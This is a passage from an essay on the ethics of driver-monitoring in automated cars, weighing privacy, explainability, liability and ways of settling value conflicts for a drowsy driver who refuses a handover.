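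These rules protect a nurse who often drives home tired, because neither her insurer nor her employer can obtain the readings. But they leave investigators without the evidence that matters most in the roadworks crash. If the car has deleted the eyelid and gaze measurements, nobody can rerun the software to check the fitness score of 71, or find out whether the camera had stopped detecting her eyes. The driver also loses evidence that might have shown that the system should never have returned control to her.

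The rule covers warnings, so a company could argue that a system that assigns control has a different purpose and needs a record. Until a regulator agrees, deleting the data is probably the safer legal choice.

The three conceptions of privacy described earlier lead to different rules for records. If privacy means secrecy, almost no record is acceptable. If it means control, the driver decides who sees her record, although she might withhold it from someone she had injured. If it means respect for the norms of the setting, a crash investigator could see the data but her employer could not. This last conception fits best, since people already accept that investigators may examine a damaged car.

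A different design could remove much of the conflict. The car could hold the last two minutes of measurements, as numbers without images, in memory that it constantly overwrites. It would save them at every offer or transfer of control and delete them after half an hour unless a crash had occurred. An independent body would hold the key to the saved data. If 50 of a million handovers were followed by a crash within that time, the data from the other 999,950 would be deleted.

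Auditors also need to study errors that hurt nobody, but this design deletes the records of them. Drivers could volunteer for longer recording, but volunteers may drive differently from other drivers. Fiorentino and colleagues recommend calibrating cameras with synthetic (computer-generated) data. They expect such data to eliminate inaccuracies, which is too optimistic. If the people who generate the synthetic faces overlook drooping eyelids, the data will omit them too.

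### Accuracy against explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that simple models often predict as well as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful variables, such as a patient's age or blood pressure. She was disputing many engineers' assumption that the most accurate model will be the hardest to explain. In 2015, for example, Rich Caruana and colleagues found that a model that showed doctors the effect of each factor on a graph predicted deaths from pneumonia about as well as much more opaque models.

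People could also see a dangerous mistake in the readable model, which predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. These patients had died less often in the data because hospitals had given them more intensive care. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put them at risk. An opaque model could learn the same pattern and score well on test data without anyone noticing the error.

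In a mediating system, opaque models are more useful for reading a face than for assigning control. Software that finds eyelids in an image works with thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually, and opaque neural networks do this much better than hand-written rules. But the decision about control may need only a few inputs. Vermunt's model has 64 states, so a regulator could read its whole policy in a 64-row table. In the running example, the whole policy is to switch when the chance that the driver is unfit exceeds 44%.

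A company could instead train one network to go straight from video to a forecast such as "unfit in twelve minutes". The network might pick up signs of fatigue that no engineer had thought to list, but it would leave no eyelid measurement to check. Fiorentino and colleagues favour separate layers for sensors, image processing, analysis and response, each with its own validation criteria. Engineers can then change one layer without revalidating the whole chain.

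No published test seems to have compared readable and opaque detectors on the same sleepy drivers, so the size of any trade-off is unknown. The earlier figures can be used to estimate how much extra accuracy would reduce crash risk. Among drivers who are drowsy 20% of the time, a readable detector that catches 90% of drowsy moments gives a risk of 2.06 crashes per million stretches. If an opaque detector caught 95% with the same rate of false alarms, the risk would fall to 2.01, which is a small reduction in exchange for losing the ability to check a decision. But if the readable detector caught only 40%, its risk would be 2.56, and a regulator would have good reason to accept the opaque one.

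Designers should accept opaque software for finding eyelids, because people can check its output against labelled images. The rule that assigns control should stay readable unless a company can show how many crashes an opaque rule would prevent.

Explanations can also conflict with privacy. Slides by Van de Poel, published by the Dutch information professionals' association KNVI, describe NarxCare, software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. A woman couldn't get opioids because of her high score, which probably resulted from the software counting medicine for her pets. An explanation might have exposed the error, but it could also have revealed private details. In the car, passengers also hear a spoken message about the driver's eyelids. If one of them is her manager, she may prefer a message on the display.

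### The right to overrule and liability

Fossa and colleagues observe that treating people as free agents also means holding them responsible, to the extent that they can exercise their freedom. A driver who may refuse the car's offer can therefore expect to be held responsible for refusing it. Guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales lists driving while knowingly deprived of sleep as an example of dangerous driving, and a log of the refused offer could help to prove that the driver knew she was sleep-deprived.

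A driver's right to overrule the automation may also make her liable when she doesn't use it. If the automation heads for a stationary trailer and she could have braked, a court may ask why she didn't, particularly in Germany, where drivers must take over if the need is obvious.

Fear of blame could push people to accept poor recommendations. In a 2021 experiment, Kevin Tobia and colleagues asked 2,000 American adults to judge doctors who had received advice from an AI system. When the system recommended standard care, doctors who rejected the advice were more likely to be blamed than those who followed it. If jurors judge drivers in the same way, a driver who is fit to drive might hand over control just to protect herself in court.

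The maker's incentives would be worse if it paid for every crash after a switch and for none after a refusal. It would then pay for 5 crashes per million stretches if the car took over and for none of the 6.4 if the driver kept control, so the more dangerous option would cost it less. Switching would cost the maker less only if it also paid more than 78% of the cost of crashes after a refusal.

When an automated car always follows traffic rules, its driver can also end up taking control to break them. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 experts on automated vehicles, 12 from universities and 6 from industry. The experts were shown a car stuck behind a cyclist on a road where double yellow lines forbid overtaking. The opposite lane was empty, and the passenger had to get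 to the office in time for an important meeting. Five experts described how the person might take the wheel and overtake. The carmaker could then truthfully report that its automation had not broken the rule.

Removing the override would end the driver's liability for using it, but also remove her protection against the machine's mistakes. A better solution is to hold her liable only when she had a real choice. As with approvals of an agent's requests, a refusal should count against her only if she was properly informed, had time to think and had a workable alternative. Not intervening should count against her only if she had a duty to watch the road and enough time to act.

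### Ways to settle a conflict

Van de Poel distinguishes conflicts between values from conflicts between people. A lighter car uses less energy but has less room for safety equipment, so even a designer working alone has to choose between sustainability and safety. If carmakers and environmental groups disagree about how much sustainability matters, better engineering may not help, and they need a fair way to decide.

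If designers rank the values in a fixed order, the higher-ranked value always takes priority, so anyone can predict and audit the result. But if safety comes first without exception, even a tiny reduction in risk justifies any loss of freedom or privacy. One interviewed expert pointed out that a car that had to avoid all risk might never move.

The interviews also show how hard it is to apply a ranking. The experts treated safety as non-negotiable, but some gave it as a reason to stay behind the cyclist and others as a reason to overtake. They treated obeying the law as conditional, and only one, a legal specialist, said explicitly that the car should stay behind. Suryana and colleagues conclude that fixed hierarchies are difficult to build into a car. They propose that a car may depart from a traffic rule for comfort or efficiency if safety is fully maintained. Read strictly, this condition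 would never permit overtaking the cyclist, because overtaking always adds some risk. The researchers found their experts through professional networks and referrals. They also asked what the car would do, so some answers were predictions rather than advice.

Designers can avoid ranking values by setting a minimum acceptable level for each one and accepting any design that meets them all. When governments banned the CFC gases used in refrigerators, engineers looked for a replacement that was not too flammable, too toxic or too long-lived in the atmosphere. HFC-134a, one of the leading candidates, met all three limits, but governments later restricted it too because it strongly warms the climate. The method depends on having good reasons for each threshold, and it rejects a design that narrowly misses one even if that design is far better in every other respect.

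The weighing method puts everything on one scale, often money. It can account for how much each option gains or loses, but somebody has to decide how much each kind of gain or loss is worth. In the refusal case, switching prevents 1.4 serious crashes per million stretches, so the car would overrule about 714,000 refusals for each one it prevented, including about 286,000 from fit drivers. Designers would have to judge how many overruled drivers are equivalent to one crash, because they can't calculate it.

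They might hope to avoid an exchange rate by counting how many values favour each option. Suppose the driver could also stop at the next services:

| Value | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Stop | Switch | Keep driving |
| Her own choice | Keep driving | Stop | Switch |
| Comfort | Switch | Keep driving | Stop |

Two of the three values favour stopping over switching, two favour switching over driving on, and two favour driving on over stopping, so counting values doesn't produce a winner. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no general method can combine rankings of three or more options into one overall ranking while meeting all of a few modest conditions. His proof concerned voters, but it also applies to values. Designers can avoid this problem only by adding information, such as how much safer one option is than another.

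A redesign may remove the conflict. After a flood killed more than 1,800 people in the Netherlands in 1953, the government planned to dam the Eastern Scheldt, a tidal estuary. The dam would have protected people but destroyed a valuable habitat. In 1972 a group of students proposed a barrier that would stay open in normal weather and close during storms, and the Dutch eventually built one. For other conflicts, such a solution may not exist or may cost too much.

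Van de Poel also suggests respecification, which means looking for another adequate way to specify the values. Designers can use this to cheat, for example by defining human autonomy as whatever the driver would want when rested. Every takeover then counts as respecting her autonomy by definition, even if she refuses it.

Finally, the people affected can decide. In one method, designers leave out value dams, which are features that some people strongly oppose, and include value flows, which are features that most people want. Sending eyelid data to insurers would probably be a dam. But Van de Poel warns that negotiated compromises may favour powerful groups, and a design that they accept can still be morally unacceptable. Carmakers and motoring clubs can send representatives to a meeting about refusals more easily than the road workers a tired driver might hit.

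### The driver who refuses

The result depends heavily on the method, as three rules show. A safety-first ranking picks the option with the lowest total risk. A threshold rule lets her drive unless her risk exceeds 7, equivalent to a 67% chance that she is unfit. A negotiated delay gives her two minutes to reconsider and offers a stop at services ten minutes ahead. The last row describes a fair division of responsibility, though a court today might not follow it.

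| | Safety-first ranking | Threshold of 7 | Negotiated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Takes over | Leaves her in control | Slows down and asks again |
| Message | "Car is driving. Your eyes were closing. Press to stop at services." | "You are driving. Your eyes are closing for longer. Rest soon." | "Your eyes are closing for longer. Stop at services in 10 minutes, or let the car drive?" |
| Record, besides the estimate and her refusal | Both risk figures and the takeover | The limit and who approved it | Each request and reply, and how the delay ended |
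| Who answers for a crash | The maker | The driver for driving on; the maker and regulator for the limit | The driver for an informed refusal; the maker for the delay and any takeover |

A ranking that puts safety first also has to specify whose safety comes first. With injuries divided as in the earlier example, the takeover cuts the total from 6.4 to 5 but raises the harm to others from 0.64 to 3. A "safety-first" rule based on total harm would therefore favor the takeover, while one that put other people's safety first would leave her in control.

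The threshold rule respects her choice, but its result depends on a number that is easy to dispute. With a limit of 6, the car would take over. But if the estimate of 60% could be wrong by ten percentage points either way, her true risk could be anywhere between 5.5 and 7.3, so she may be under the limit. Designers could reduce accidental takeovers by requiring several readings above the limit. They could also base the limit on a risk that society has already judged. In a study published in 2000, Ann Williamson and Anne-Marie Feyer found that people who had been awake for 17 to 19 hours did as badly on some tests as people with 0.05% alcohol in their blood, the legal limit for driving in many countries.

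The negotiated delay adds an option that neither she nor the system had proposed. Suppose the risk of driving is spread evenly over the forty minutes, and switching to the automation adds its transfer risk of 1 whenever it happens. If she accepts the automation after two minutes, the total risk is 0.32 for her two minutes, 3.8 for the automation's 38 minutes and 1 for the transfer. That makes 5.12, compared with 5 for an immediate takeover, so waiting adds only 0.12. If she drives to the services, sleeps, and finishes the stretch fit to drive, the total is 2.35. If she keeps refusing and drives on, it is 6.4. If nobody accepts the automation, the delay is safer on average than an immediate takeover when more than about 35% of refusing drivers choose the services. If the handover at the roadworks adds another 1 to the risk of switching, the threshold falls to about 10%.

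Nobody knows whether that many would. Shan treated conflicts over drowsiness as a matter of comfort, so a drowsy driver who refused would hear only one friendly request. She reserved the two commanding requests for unreliable automation. One friendly request is too weak when there is a 60% chance that the driver is unfit. In her virtual-reality test with 22 people, some didn't connect a distracting phone call with the "extra comfort" that the car offered. Participants who also rated "You can take the call. Let me take over for you" found it more persuasive. They were rating messages in a safe room, so the test can't predict what a sleepy driver would do on a motorway.

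The best rule for this case combines the delay with a limit on the driver's estimated risk. She was awake enough to refuse, and two more minutes add little risk, so the car should negotiate first. If she still refuses, she keeps control as long as the risk stays below the limit. If the risk rises above the limit or she stops responding, the car takes over, but only to reach the services or another safe place. A regulator should set the limit after hearing from carmakers, night-shift workers and other road users.

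Suppose she refuses twice, stays below the limit and hits a lorry five minutes later. If she was drifting off, she bears much of the responsibility, because she knew the reason for the offer and could have stopped. The maker has to produce the estimate, the messages and the evidence for its detector, and it should bear a larger share if any of them is missing. But there was a 40% chance that she was fit, and if the measurements show that she was alert and the lorry had swerved into her lane, she was not at fault for refusing.
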